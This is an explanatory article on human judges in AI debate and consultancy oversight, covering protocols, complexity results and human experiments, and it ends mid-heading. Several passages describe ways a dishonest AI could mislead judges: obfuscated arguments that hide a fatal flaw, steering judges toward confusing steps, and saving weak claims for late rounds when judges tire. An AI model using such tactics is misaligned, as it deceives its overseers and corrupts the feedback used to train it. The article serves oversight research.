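# Attention and Stamina Limits of Human Judges in Multi-Round AI Oversight

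## What multi-round oversight asks of a human judge

In multi-round oversight, a person supervises an artificial intelligence (AI) system through dialogue. This person, the judge, reads an exchange in which AI systems argue for answers or respond to questions, may also ask questions, and then decides which answer is right. Researchers designed these methods for work that a person cannot assess just by looking at the result. The general problem of how people can supervise systems that know more or reason better than they do is called scalable oversight.

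In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers show people a model's outputs, record which ones they prefer, and train the model to produce more of that kind. This works as long as people can see which output is better. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the example of a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, call the human the emerging weak link, because outputs grow longer and more complex with each generation of models while oversight still ends with a human judgement. Dialogue is meant to reduce the judge's work by having an AI that knows the material find the doubtful part, so that the judge can rule on that part instead of the whole output.

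### Debate, consultancy and interactive proof

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a zero-sum game between two AIs. Both AIs see a question, state opposing answers, and take turns making short statements to defend them. A human judge then decides which of them said the most useful true things. The proposal rests on the empirical claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

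A debate can be short because it leaves out most of the argument. All the points and counterpoints that bear on a question form a tree, usually far too large to read. Two strong debaters follow a single path through it, each choosing the best reply available, and the end of that path is evidence about the whole tree. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go. An amateur who cannot assess a single professional move can still watch one game, count the score and get a fair idea of who plays better.

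"AI Safety via Debate" also gives a mathematical reason for wanting more statements. Let H stand for the judge, treated as a fast algorithm that takes in a question q and whatever the debaters said, and returns yes or no. With one statement x from one AI, the system can settle whether there is something the AI could say that would rightly earn a yes, written ∃x H(q, x). With a reply y from an opponent, it can settle whether there is an x that earns a yes whatever the opponent says, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each further statement adds another "there is" (∃) or "for all" (∀). If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the size of the question, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The gain comes entirely from the added statements, since H stays the same.

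*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy, a format with no opponent, as a baseline for measuring debate. One adviser, assigned the right or wrong answer by coin flip, argues for it to a judge who can ask questions. The format was meant as a worst case of RLHF, in which a single model tries to please a person who cannot check it. With nobody else to point out what the adviser left unsaid, the judge has to draw it out. The judges in the study agreed that consultancies felt considerably harder than debates.

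In an interactive proof, a concept from computer science, a powerful prover tries to convince a weak verifier. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, illustrate this with a conference schedule that an AI claims has no conflicts. The organizer lists the J requirements that the claim implies, draws one at random, and asks the AI for the relevant records. Suppose the draw concerns a speaker named Lee, whose keynote runs from 10:00 to 10:30 and whose panel starts at 10:15. The check fails, and one failure is enough to reject the schedule. A pass is much weaker evidence, because a single draw exposes an existing conflict with a probability of at least 1/J, which is small for a long list. The organizer therefore has to repeat the draw until there are enough passes to accept the schedule.

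All three methods proceed in rounds. A round is one cycle in which each AI speaks once and the judge may respond.

### One debate from the judge's seat

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on holiday. Their example fits easily into the turn order that Michael and colleagues used with human judges. The judge's question, the departure date and the percentages are illustrative additions.

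The judge reads the question, Alaska or Bali, and enters a starting credence (the judge's current probability for an answer) of 50 per cent for each. Both debaters write opening statements without seeing each other's. Alice argues for Alaska, and Bob argues for Bali because it is warmer. The judge leans toward Bali, enters 70 per cent, and must decide whether to stop or ask for another round. The judge continues and asks whether anything could prevent a trip to Bali. Alice answers that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob, who has read Alice's answer, replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge sees both replies together, finds that the departure date is five weeks away, and ends the debate with a final credence of 90 per cent in Bali, which is the verdict.

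The judge only had to compare two weeks with five, not beaches, prices or climates. Debate takes little effort to judge because it narrows a dispute to a single comparison like this one. That also makes it fragile, since a judge who misreads the calendar will find nothing else in the transcript to correct the mistake.

The demands on a judge depend heavily on who decides when the debate ends. Irving and colleagues note that the judge might have felt sure of Bali after the openings, having forgotten about the passport, and sure of Alaska after Alice's reply, not knowing about the faster service. In their design the debate therefore ends when a debater sees no way to change the judge's mind and resigns, not when the judge feels confident. Michael and colleagues let the judge decide but penalised delay. The judge's score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the final credence in the correct answer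 and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Moving from 70 to 90 per cent on the correct answer adds 0.36 to the score, while an extra round subtracts 0.05. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, fixed the length in advance. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words, a limit they set to keep the attention of their human judges.

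The formula applies the same penalty of 0.05 to every round, although the tenth round is surely harder than the second for a judge whose concentration is running out.

### The assumption that the judge does not wear out

Computer scientists who study interactive proofs usually take the verifier to be a program that makes no mistakes, however many checks it has already done, and the proof's guarantees depend on this. If the hundredth check is less reliable than the first, passing it is weaker evidence, and a verifier who counts the two equally will accept claims too readily.

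Debate theory makes a slightly looser version of this assumption about people. UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* models the human as an oracle, H: X → ΔY, that maps each question in the set X to a probability distribution over answers. The model allows for both random noise and systematic error, but the distribution doesn't depend on the time or on what the person has already read. A question asked in the fifth minute and again in the ninetieth therefore gets the same distribution both times. The paper's proposed remedy has the same limit, because it assumes that the human answers an unknown set of questions wrongly, making up at most a small fraction ε of the total. That set can change as a judge tires, since the same question may get a right answer early in a case and a wrong one late.

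Irving and colleagues anticipated part of the difficulty when they imagined a debate of 100 statements whose judge can understand only three consecutive statements at a time. The theorem still holds, because a judge can in principle verify each local step and then look at the result, much as an amateur can check that every move in a Go game was legal. They suspected that real people judging this way would make more errors, and called this an empirical question. Eight years later, *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still lists debates too long for a human to follow among the method's risks.

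Zhang and colleagues replace the assumption with a minimum probability, c_m, that the human carries out check m correctly. Since each check has its own c_m, the values can fall as a review goes on. The model also caps the number of rounds to represent limited attention and fatigue. Users of the model have to supply the values of c_m. The accompanying simulations use a second AI as the verifier, so they do not measure human reliability.

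### Rounds in a case, minutes in a session, cases in a day

"Too long" can mean three things for a judge. A case, meaning one question with its exchange and verdict, can have too many rounds. A session, meaning one unbroken sitting, can last too many minutes. A day can hold too many cases. The three often rise together, which makes them easy to confuse, but a protocol can change any of them and leave the others alone. Take a judge who reads twelve rounds in a day at five minutes each:

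| Arrangement | Rounds per case | Longest session | Cases in the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long case without a break | 12 | 60 minutes | 1 |
| The same case in four sittings | 12 | 15 minutes | 1 |
| Six short cases back to back | 2 | 60 minutes | 6 |

The reading time is one hour in every row. If judges do badly at the end of the long case when they work without a break, but well when they take it in four sittings, the cause was the time spent without a break. If they do badly on the long case both ways and well on the short cases, the length of the case is the more likely cause. A rule that limits only the number of rounds in a case would still let a judge hear forty short cases in a day, and one case could still last a week if the rule limited only the length of a sitting.

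Published debate experiments cover little of this space. Carro and colleagues had 507 people judge a single debate each, so the results don't show how people judge a second or later case in a day. Human debates in the study by Michael and colleagues lasted 2.7 rounds on average. Their judges judged many cases over several months, but could log in at any time to take a turn, so one case might stretch over several sittings. (They use the word "session" for a whole debate or consultancy.) Neither team varied the length of a sitting.

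### Four causes of worse judgement late in a case

If a judge's decisions get worse in the late rounds, the judge may be tired, or their attention may have lapsed at an important moment. The transcript may have grown too long for anyone to hold in mind. The judge may also have settled on an answer early and stopped weighing what came after.

Judges tire as they work, and they carry that tiredness from one case into the next. The sign of this is that someone who handled the second round well in the first case of the day handles it poorly in the sixth. Shortening the sixth case helps little if the judge still has to work through the five before it. Rest and a smaller caseload help more because they reduce the tiredness itself.

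A judge's attention can lapse in the first round, before fatigue sets in. Michael and colleagues tagged each wrong verdict in their human debates with its likely causes, and in 38 per cent the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater. Cases ran to about 1,000 words, so length probably doesn't explain the lapses, although the percentage rests on only about two dozen wrong verdicts. UK AISI expects particular trouble where failures are rare, as when an auditor reviews material that is nearly all fine. A break may refresh that auditor, but the failures will be just as rare afterwards. Changing the task helps, for example by mixing in known failures or having the judge write down a result for every check.

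A transcript can be too long for even a rested and attentive judge, who must remember statement 4 to notice that statement 97 contradicts it. The remedy is to reduce how much the judge has to remember. Michael and colleagues built an interface that listed every quotation in a side panel, in story order, so that judges could see how the pieces fitted together. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the organizer keeps a private record of the requirements drawn and their results.

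A judge can commit to an answer too early even when rested and working from good notes. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the habit of judging an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. A judge who has privately decided for Bali will read the passport objection as a quibble. Michael and colleagues found that the judge had stopped after a single round in a quarter of the wrong debate verdicts they examined. In another 8 per cent, the judge had stopped immediately after changing sides, which is the opposite fault of trusting the latest argument too much. They suggest requiring one more round in both situations. This rule would limit when a judge may commit, but it would only prolong the work for a tired judge.

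A remedy for one problem can worsen another. A break relieves tiredness but gives the judge time to forget the early rounds. An additional round guards against a hasty verdict but lengthens the transcript. A designer therefore needs to know why late verdicts are worse before choosing a remedy.

### Who pays for a lapse

A wrong verdict first harms the person who relies on it. If the organizer misreads the two times and approves the schedule, Lee is scheduled to be in two rooms at 10:15. The damage is limited to one conference, and somebody will notice the mistake.

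A judge's mistake does more damage when a model is trained on the verdict. Debate is a zero-sum game, so a wrong decision rewards the AI that misled the judge and penalises the one that told the truth. In Irving and colleagues' design, debates take place during training, and the model can afterwards answer without one, which leaves its users no transcript to recheck. Because human time is expensive, they also propose training a second model to predict the judge's decisions and letting it judge most debates. If the human judge tends to skim the last rounds, the second model would learn to judge the same way and would do so in debates that no person sees. UK AISI's sketch of a safety argument for debate uses a simulated judge of this kind, and lists good human input among the assumptions that still need to be defended.

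Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that optimising for human approval concentrates a model's remaining mistakes where reviewers are least likely to catch them. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) offers evidence for this from AI judges in a set-up close to consultancy, where the reward depended on a judge's opinion of the answer it saw. The paper treats debate as a separate case, because an opponent can point out errors.

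These studies did not test whether debaters can exploit a human judge's waning stamina in the same way, so this is an inference. Carro and colleagues, for example, did not train their debaters against the judge. Still, while random lapses average out over a large enough sample, a debater trained to win could learn to exploit lapses that reliably come in the fifth round. It could save its weakest claim until then, or drag out the case until the judge gets there.

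## Deciding what the judge has to read and check

A debater gains little from dragging out a case if the judge never has to read most of it. So before setting limits on rounds or minutes, a designer has to decide how much of the exchange the judge will see.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate between two AIs over a large change to a program. One AI wrote the change and the other reviews it. The debate narrows as the holiday debate did. The AIs argue first about one function, then about a single call to a library, and finally about which version of that library the production system runs. The judge can look up the version without understanding the rest of the change, which might be thousands of lines long.

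### A million steps and 23 bits

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) quantify this saving in *Debate is efficient with your time*. They model the question as a function f that maps n input bits to 0 or 1. Alice argues for 0, Bob argues for 1, and they take turns adding to a transcript. The judge looks up individual bits of the input or the transcript and can choose each one based on the bits already read. The debate query complexity of f, or DQC(f), is the smallest number of look-ups that lets the honest debater always win, whatever the other debater writes. The transcript can be any length.

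The technique that keeps the number small is protocol cross-examination, which has little in common with a lawyer's questioning of a witness. Suppose a circuit of AND and OR gates computes f, each gate has two inputs, and everybody knows the wiring. The debate then goes as follows:

1. Alice writes down the output of every gate, including the last one, which gives the answer.
2. Bob accepts the computation or writes the number of one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. If the last gate reads 1, he can simply point to that.
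3. The judge reads Bob's number, goes to that gate, and reads Alice's value for its output and the values of its two inputs.
4. Bob wins if the output is wrong, for example if Alice wrote 1 for an AND gate with inputs 1 and 0. He also wins if he pointed to the last gate and it reads 1. Otherwise Alice wins.

If every gate followed from its inputs, the last one would be right too. A false answer therefore means there is at least one faulty gate for Bob to find, and there are none if Alice is honest.

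Bob's number takes log₂(size) bits, where size is the number of gates, and the gate takes three more, so DQC(f) ≤ log₂(size) + 3. For a circuit with 2²⁰ gates, the judge reads 20 + 3 = 23 bits of a transcript more than a million bits long, and doubling the number of gates adds one bit to what the judge reads.

The debaters could instead narrow the dispute by starting at the last gate and taking turns naming one input of the current gate until they reach an input to the circuit. The judge then has to read every move, which takes one bit per level of the circuit plus one more at the end. If the 2²⁰ gates are arranged in 1,024 levels, the judge reads 1,025 bits. Cross-examination gives the judge less to read because Bob goes straight to the fault, and the judge doesn't have to follow the route there.

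No protocol can do much better than this. A judge who looks up ℓ bits, choosing each after seeing the last, can reach fewer than 2^ℓ different bits across all possible runs. When the answer depends on all n input bits, the judge must be able to reach every one of them, so ℓ must be at least log₂ n. A judge who chooses bits at random and may be wrong a third of the time still needs at least log₂ n − 3 look-ups.

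The main theorem extends the result from circuits to all of PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a limited amount of extra advice for each input length. This class includes everything that efficient debate can decide. For any of these problems, the judge needs only O(log n) look-ups, meaning at most a constant times log n. The debaters first hold an ordinary debate. Alice then writes out the computation that the judge would have performed on the transcript, and Bob points to one step of it. If that computation needs n^c gates, the bound is c·log₂ n + 3. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a figure of around 20 look-ups for an input of a million bits, which is log₂ n alone. With c = 3, the bound would be 63, still a tiny part of the transcript.

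### From bits to human judgements

Twenty of the 23 bits specify an address, which an interface could reduce to a single click, and the other three make up one very easy judgement. The number of bits therefore doesn't measure how many judgements the judge makes or how long they take. In an argument written in ordinary language, a single step might be the claim that a clause in a contract covers subcontractors, which a lawyer could spend an hour on.

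In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) treat a task as a long computation that occasionally asks for a human judgement. Under suitable assumptions, they prove that two competing AIs need to ask a person for only a constant number of these judgements, however long the computation runs. The AIs use their own predictions of human answers for the rest. In the example of an AI that drafts contracts, a human rater would see the same small number of sentences whether the contract had ten pages or a thousand.

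In return, the AIs have to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. For the program above, the author would have to document every piece of the code thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the human-readable form of a computation can be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the form an AI can judge is short.

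A step also has to make sense by itself. A judge can check a version number without context, but whether two passages of a contract conflict may depend on a definition forty pages earlier, and a judge who has to read those forty pages saves little effort. The 2023 model includes the length of each question in the work of checking, but it doesn't guarantee that the question will be short.

The DQC theorems also assume a judge who never errs. In cross-examination, a judge who gets one check in ten wrong will get one verdict in ten wrong. A dishonest Bob could make this worse by pointing to whichever sound step is most likely to confuse the judge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras let the human answers vary at random, and the usual remedy is to repeat the debate and take the majority outcome. But as Zhang and colleagues observe, formal work of this kind defines what is correct by the human's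 judgements. Zhang and colleagues' own model does not, so it gives a different way to calculate how long a review should be.

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that splitting a task will always produce questions with clear answers. To assess whether an AI is safe, someone has to decide how much evidence a given experiment provides, and experts may disagree about that no matter how narrow a protocol makes the question. Splitting is still worthwhile if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how often that is true in alignment research.

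### A different judge for every step

If people can judge steps separately, a protocol can give each step to a different person, so nobody has to stay alert through a long case. William Saunders and colleagues at the research organisation Ought tried this approach, which they called factored evaluation, in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020).

An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90 per cent likely to be true, or at least 90 per cent likely to be false. The expert then built a case for the claim from subclaims, each supported by quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that undermined the case. Each judge saw one step, either a subclaim with its quotations or the main claim with its subclaims, and estimated the probability that the subclaim or main claim was true. Judges of the main claim had to assume that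 all its subclaims were correct. At least four people judged every step, and the method accepted a claim only if all its steps passed.

The analysis covered 2,722 judgements of 49 claims, 24 true and 25 false. Without evidence, people did no better than chance. With subclaims, which made about four steps per claim, the method accepted 10 of the true claims and one of the false ones, so it was right 69 per cent of the time. Rejecting every claim would have been right 51 per cent of the time. Even this modest gain depended on how the researchers chose, after seeing the data, to combine several judges' probabilities and set the threshold for accepting a claim. They reached 69 per cent by relying almost entirely on the most sceptical judge of each step and using a low threshold of 23 per cent. Using the median judge and a threshold of 75 per cent lowered accuracy to 55 per cent.

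The combined verdicts were this unstable because judges disagreed widely about the same step. Judges also tended to believe what they read. For most steps the average probability was above 50 per cent, even when the claim was false. Requiring every step to pass can also reject true claims. If a panel passes a sound step nine times in ten, a sound four-step argument passes only about two times in three.

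Other mistakes came from the splitting itself. Under one setting, judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases they had not noticed that the evidence for part of the claim was missing. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The quotations called them rich "kids" and "brats", which seemed to fit. The rest of the review showed that they were older, for example by mentioning that one had finished college, but the second expert could not show this in a 200-character quotation. Anyone who had read the whole review would have been much more likely to notice.

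Using a fresh judge for each step spares judges the long transcript and the tiredness built up over earlier steps. Designers cannot estimate the size of this benefit from the Ought experiment, because it had no comparison group in which one person judged the whole argument, it did not track time on task, and many participants judged several steps of the same argument. The experiment did show drawbacks of splitting, since the judges lost context and applied very different standards. Ought proposed better training for judges and rebuttals that explain the problem in words instead of only quoting. Claims with subclaims did not do clearly better than claims backed directly by quotations, so the results also don't support splitting arguments more finely.

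### When no single step looks wrong

Cross-examination works only if Bob can find the faulty step. In a circuit of a million gates, he can do this by recomputing every gate. Barnes and Christiano found in *Debate update* (2020) that debaters arguing in ordinary language often could not find the faulty step. In their experiments, people debated physics questions in front of human judges, and a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

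Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. It has many steps, only a few of which are flawed, and both debaters know the conclusion is wrong but not where the flaws are. The honest debater can say only that any given step has a small chance of being false, which a dishonest critic can also say about a long, sound argument.

For example, let x be the product of two very large primes that neither debater knows. Both know from a fast test that x has factors, but not what they are. Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and x into intervals and claims that each contains no factor of x. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but to identify it he would have to find a factor, which is infeasible for a number this large. If he guesses, Alice divides the interval he picks in the same way, and this repeats until the range is small enough for the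 judge to check. The judge will almost certainly find no factor in that range and rule for Alice.

An attentive judge might find that argument suspicious, and Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to defeat debate. Their physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones. The dishonest debater builds such an argument by picking a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, arguing for it, and repeating this many times. By the end, the debater either has something true to defend or has collected enough false assumptions to support the wrong answer.

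Honest arguments were also hard to judge. Two that Barnes and Christiano laid out had around 30 steps each, with less than half of the argument expanded. At the ends of the branches, where the judge would have to rule, the largest gap between the two sides' probabilities was about 100 per cent against 96. To favour the honest debater, the judge would often have needed to be at least 99 per cent sure, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

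Reading somewhat more of the transcript does not solve this. If one of 1,000 steps is wrong, a judge who checks 20 at random has a 2 per cent chance of coming across it. A judge who reads all 1,000 does the work that debate was meant to avoid, and still has to spot one error among 999 correct steps.

### Arguments that survive a few mistakes

Obfuscation works because one hidden mistake can overturn the whole argument. Some newer protocols respond by ruling out arguments that are so easily overturned.

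In prover-estimator debate, the protocol that *Avoiding Obfuscation* introduced, Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob gives each one a probability. Alice then has to pick a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If one of q subclaims is false and nobody can tell which, Bob gives each a 1/q chance of being false, and Alice has almost nothing to gain by challenging him. At the end of the chain, a human judgement settles the score. The drawback is that Alice will also lose with a correct argument if small changes in the probabilities could upset it. The guarantee that Bob can beat a dishonest Alice holds on average over many questions, not for each one. (An early version of the main theorem contained an error, which three of the authors found and corrected.)

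*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee that holds for every individual question. Suppose Alice says that a statistical assumption is justified because most of 99 published papers support it, and she claims that 66 do. If there is no majority, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Bob can check one of the 66 at random and has a better than one in four chance of finding a false one. If Alice claims only 50 papers, a single false claim would be enough to change the result, and Bob would have to check them all. The protocol therefore lets Bob object that her argument is too sensitive, and she loses.

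The measure of sensitivity, ρ (rho), is about 4 in the example with 66 papers. If the debate goes through d levels of subclaims before it reaches a person, one run exposes a false claim with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d. Each run ends in one human judgement, but catching a false claim reliably takes many runs. The figures below assume ρ = 4, 99 subclaims at every level, and a judge who makes no errors:

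| Levels (d) | Chance that one run exposes a false claim | Runs for a 95% chance of exposing it | Judgements needed to check everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 4 | 11 | 99 |
| 2 | 1 in 16 | 47 | 9,801 |
| 3 | 1 in 64 | 191 | 970,299 |

Taken literally, this means a person might have to make 191 judgements on a single claim, rather than one small check per debate. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can only put questions to human judgement and cannot examine how people reach their answers. However, their count treats Bob and the judge as one checker. If Bob predicts human answers well, he could carry out most of the runs alone and bring the judge only a subclaim he expects to fail. The number of judgements a person has to make therefore depends on how accurate Bob's predictions are.

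Human error matters much more over 191 runs than over one. If a judge wrongly rejects one sound subclaim in a hundred, then over 191 independent runs about 85 per cent of true claims would have at least one subclaim rejected. If a single rejection defeats a claim, most true claims would fail. The method also saves nothing on a checklist where every item must hold, such as the conference schedule with its J requirements, because ρ is then J.

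Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, apply a similar idea to a single AI with no opponent. They require that the conclusion stay the same even if a small share ε of the human answers behind it are wrong. The number of answers a person has to check then grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε rather than with the length of the argument. They consider this requirement natural because people make mistakes anyway, and suggest meeting it by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

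A majority vote helps only if people make different mistakes. If they share a blind spot, or all answer at the end of a long shift, the fraction of wrong answers can exceed ε without anyone noticing. To choose ε, a designer would have to know how often judges are wrong. A commenter on UK AISI's proposal, which relies on a similar ε, asked how anyone could measure it when many of the questions that matter have no known answers to compare with. Experiments on debate avoid this difficulty by using questions whose answers the experimenters already know.

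## What human debate experiments show about extra rounds

Most debate experiments with human judges use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Michael and colleagues used science-fiction stories from it that averaged almost 28,000 characters, and kept only questions that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but all readers got right with unlimited time. In each debate, two debaters who had read the story defended different answers before a judge who had not. Each debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation that the interface marked as genuine.

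An extra round gives the judge more argument to read and more of the story. Two debaters can reveal up to 1.8 per cent of an average story in one round. With unlimited rounds, they would eventually reveal all of it, and the judge would know as much as they did. Michael and colleagues penalised extra rounds partly for this reason. They wanted to know what a judge could achieve with limited time and attention.

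### Letting the judge decide when to stop

The 19 participants were twelve undergraduates from New York University's debate team, six of the researchers and a master's student. Between February and August 2023 they completed 413 debates and consultancies. The debaters or consultants were people in some sessions and the language model GPT-4 in others. The judge was always a person, who chose when to stop.

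| Format | Cases | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Bits per round | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 0.09 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 0.01 | −1.24 |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 0.00 | −1.20 |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 0.01 | −1.16 |

Accuracy differed significantly between human debate and human consultancy (p = 0.04). The two AI formats did not differ significantly from each other or from the human ones.

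Bits per round measure how far the judge moved towards the right answer. The measure is log₂ of the ratio of final to starting credence in that answer, divided by the number of rounds. A judge who goes from 50 to 90 per cent in three rounds gains 0.85 bits, or 0.28 per round. The averages in the table are much lower because a confident mistake loses far more bits than a success gains. Going from 50 to 5 per cent on the right answer loses 3.3 bits, which nearly cancels four of the successful cases. The averages cover whole cases, so they don't show how much the third or fourth round added.

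In the three formats other than human debate, the average judge scored below −1, the score a judge would have received for entering 50 per cent and stopping before anyone had argued.

Michael and colleagues give different reasons for the poor results. Human consultants quoted heavily from the story, but the dishonest ones still deceived their judges 40 per cent of the time. In 52 per cent of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge never obtained the key evidence from the consultant. GPT-4 tended to repeat itself. In its debates, 35 per cent of the quoted text had already appeared, compared with 3 per cent in human debates. A judge still has to read a round of repeated quotations but learns very little from it.

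The human debates that judges decided wrongly offer some support for longer debates. In a third of them, about eight, the judge had stopped after one round or right after changing sides. In an overlapping 46 per cent, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story, which even the most alert judge could not have made up for. Another round might have given the honest debater a second chance, but these figures don't show how often it would have helped.

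In one debate that Michael and colleagues reproduce in full, the judge overlooked part of the evidence and later corrected the mistake. The question was why Pashkov, a Russian spy, sold small arms to some Cubans. One debater argued, correctly, that he wanted scapegoats for his own plans. The other argued that he wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans. After the opening statements, the judge put 70 per cent on the second answer, complaining that the first debater's evidence didn't mention arms. It did, and the debater said so in the next round. The judge admitted the mistake, writing "not sure where I was mentally last week", and moved to 60 per cent for the right answer. After a third round, the judge raised that to 99 per cent. The judge lost 0.10 points for the two extra rounds, but the rest of the score improved by 1.72.

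The judge's "last week" also shows that they had several days away from the case between the first round, when this lapse happened, and the second. Counting rounds would therefore be a poor way to estimate how tired this judge was.

Michael and colleagues meant the penalty for continuing to be mild. They say a judge who was 90 per cent confident would benefit from another round even if it raised that confidence by only two points. Judges still often stopped too early, and the researchers suspect that the time and effort of another round put them off. High confidence was not a safe reason to stop either, since judges who finished a human debate at least 95 per cent confident were right 88 per cent of the time.

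### Why longer cases can look worse

Human consultancies were longer than human debates and less accurate, but the extra length may not have caused the lower accuracy, because the judge in a consultancy has a harder task from the start. Length and difficulty are also hard to separate within a single format whenever judges choose the length themselves.

Suppose a judge who never tires hears 100 debates. Sixty are easy, so the judge stops after two rounds and gets 57 of them right, or 95 per cent. The other forty are hard, so the judge asks for five rounds and gets 26 right, or 65 per cent. Accuracy is thirty points lower in the five-round debates because the cases are harder, even though the judge read every round equally well. The extra rounds may even have helped. If the judge would have got only 22 of the hard cases right after two rounds, a designer who capped debates at two rounds because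 of this gap would lose four correct verdicts.

Tiredness could also produce the opposite pattern. A tired judge may settle for 70 per cent confidence after one round because reading another feels like too much work. Mistakes would then be concentrated in the short cases, making the long ones look better than they should. Michael and colleagues' suspicion about effort would fit this, although a judge who is impatient but not tired would do the same.

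The same problem affects data from individual rounds. Judges in the study entered a credence after each round, but the typical change in the fourth round reflects only the judges who chose to continue after the third. Those judges probably had the most confusing cases, so the data don't show how much a fourth round would change credences in easy ones.

A decline over the months of the study would be just as hard to interpret. The team developed consultancy in June and added the AI debaters in July, when the participants already had experience with human debates. Practice, a change of format and any weariness with the task would all show up together. (The gap between human debate and human consultancy did remain significant, narrowly, after the researchers allowed for differences between judges.)

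### Studies with a fixed number of rounds

When researchers fix the number of rounds, judges cannot use more rounds on harder cases. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues fixed the number in two 2022 studies, one with a single turn of argument and one with two turns. Michael and colleagues report that debate did not significantly improve accuracy in either study.

Michael and colleagues changed several things besides the number of rounds, so comparing these results with their 84 per cent, from human debates averaging 2.7 rounds, doesn't show that debate starts to work at about the third round. In the earlier studies, judges could read the story itself for 90 seconds, and may have paid little attention to arguments that added nothing to what they had learned by skimming it. They also couldn't question the debaters. And because a debate ended after at most one refutation, a debater with a false account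 never had to defend it for long. Any of these differences could explain the better result, even if the extra rounds had no effect.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had language models debate questions about QuALITY stories. Every transcript had three rounds, with up to 150 words per round from each debater or 300 from a consultant, so none had more than 900 words of argument. The researchers recruited 30 judges and kept 21 after training and a test phase. In the main experiment, each judge received 47 questions to answer over four weeks, which produced 953 judgements in total. People were right 88 per cent of the time with debate, 78 per cent with consultancy, and 60 per cent with only the question and the two answers.

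The researchers chose three rounds for practical reasons. Three was the smallest number that allowed what they considered a reasonable exchange, because a debater could attack the opponent's case in the second round and defend its own in the third. It also let the judge intervene twice and prevented judges from stopping too early, as some had in the study by Michael and colleagues. The researchers did not choose the number by comparing people's accuracy at different lengths, so it is a sensible convention rather than a measured optimum.

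A preliminary experiment with 578 judgements compared arguments of 80 to 110 words with arguments of 300 to 350 words. Over three rounds, that is about 500 to 650 words of debate against roughly 1,800 to 2,100. In all the study's experiments with GPT-4 models debating, human accuracy on debates that the judge read without intervening stayed between 86 and 92 per cent. Tripling the reading therefore seems to have made little difference, at least up to about 2,000 words. The number of rounds stayed the same, so the experiment did not test the effect of giving debaters more turns to reply to each other.

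Sixteen of the judges answered a questionnaire before the team introduced word limits. Nine found longer debate arguments easier to judge, and six saw no difference. Seven thought more than three rounds would be useful, and none said they usually decided after the first. These judges did not feel overwhelmed by the amount of reading. But their preferences are only weak evidence of how well they would judge longer debates, and none of them had tried a ten-round case in this experiment.

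Khan and colleagues also compared debates in which the judge read a finished transcript with debates in which the judge could comment or ask questions after each round. Judge accuracy was identical, which surprised the researchers because a judge who can ask questions can steer the debate towards whatever is still unclear. Asking questions takes more work, so designers have a reason to try finished transcripts first when judging time is scarce. The result may not carry over to cases where the judge has to find out what a question means before deciding it.

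Judges missed key evidence or misread the debate in 25 per cent of the debates they judged wrongly, compared with the 38 per cent that Michael and colleagues attributed to inattention. In two thirds of the wrongly judged debates, the debater with the right answer used poor quotations. Neither team's error categories distinguish early lapses from late ones, either across the rounds of a debate or across the cases in a sitting.

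Judges in the Khan study tended to be underconfident in their debate verdicts. They had at least 75 per cent confidence in 65 per cent of the cases read without intervention, and 94 per cent of those verdicts were correct. Judges in the Michael study were overconfident when they put more than 90 per cent on an answer. The stopping rule might partly explain this difference. A judge who can stop when they feel sure will sometimes stop while overconfident, whereas a judge who has to read all three rounds gets a chance to reconsider. This is a guess, because the debaters and the confidence scales also differed.

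### Three turns for people with opinions of their own

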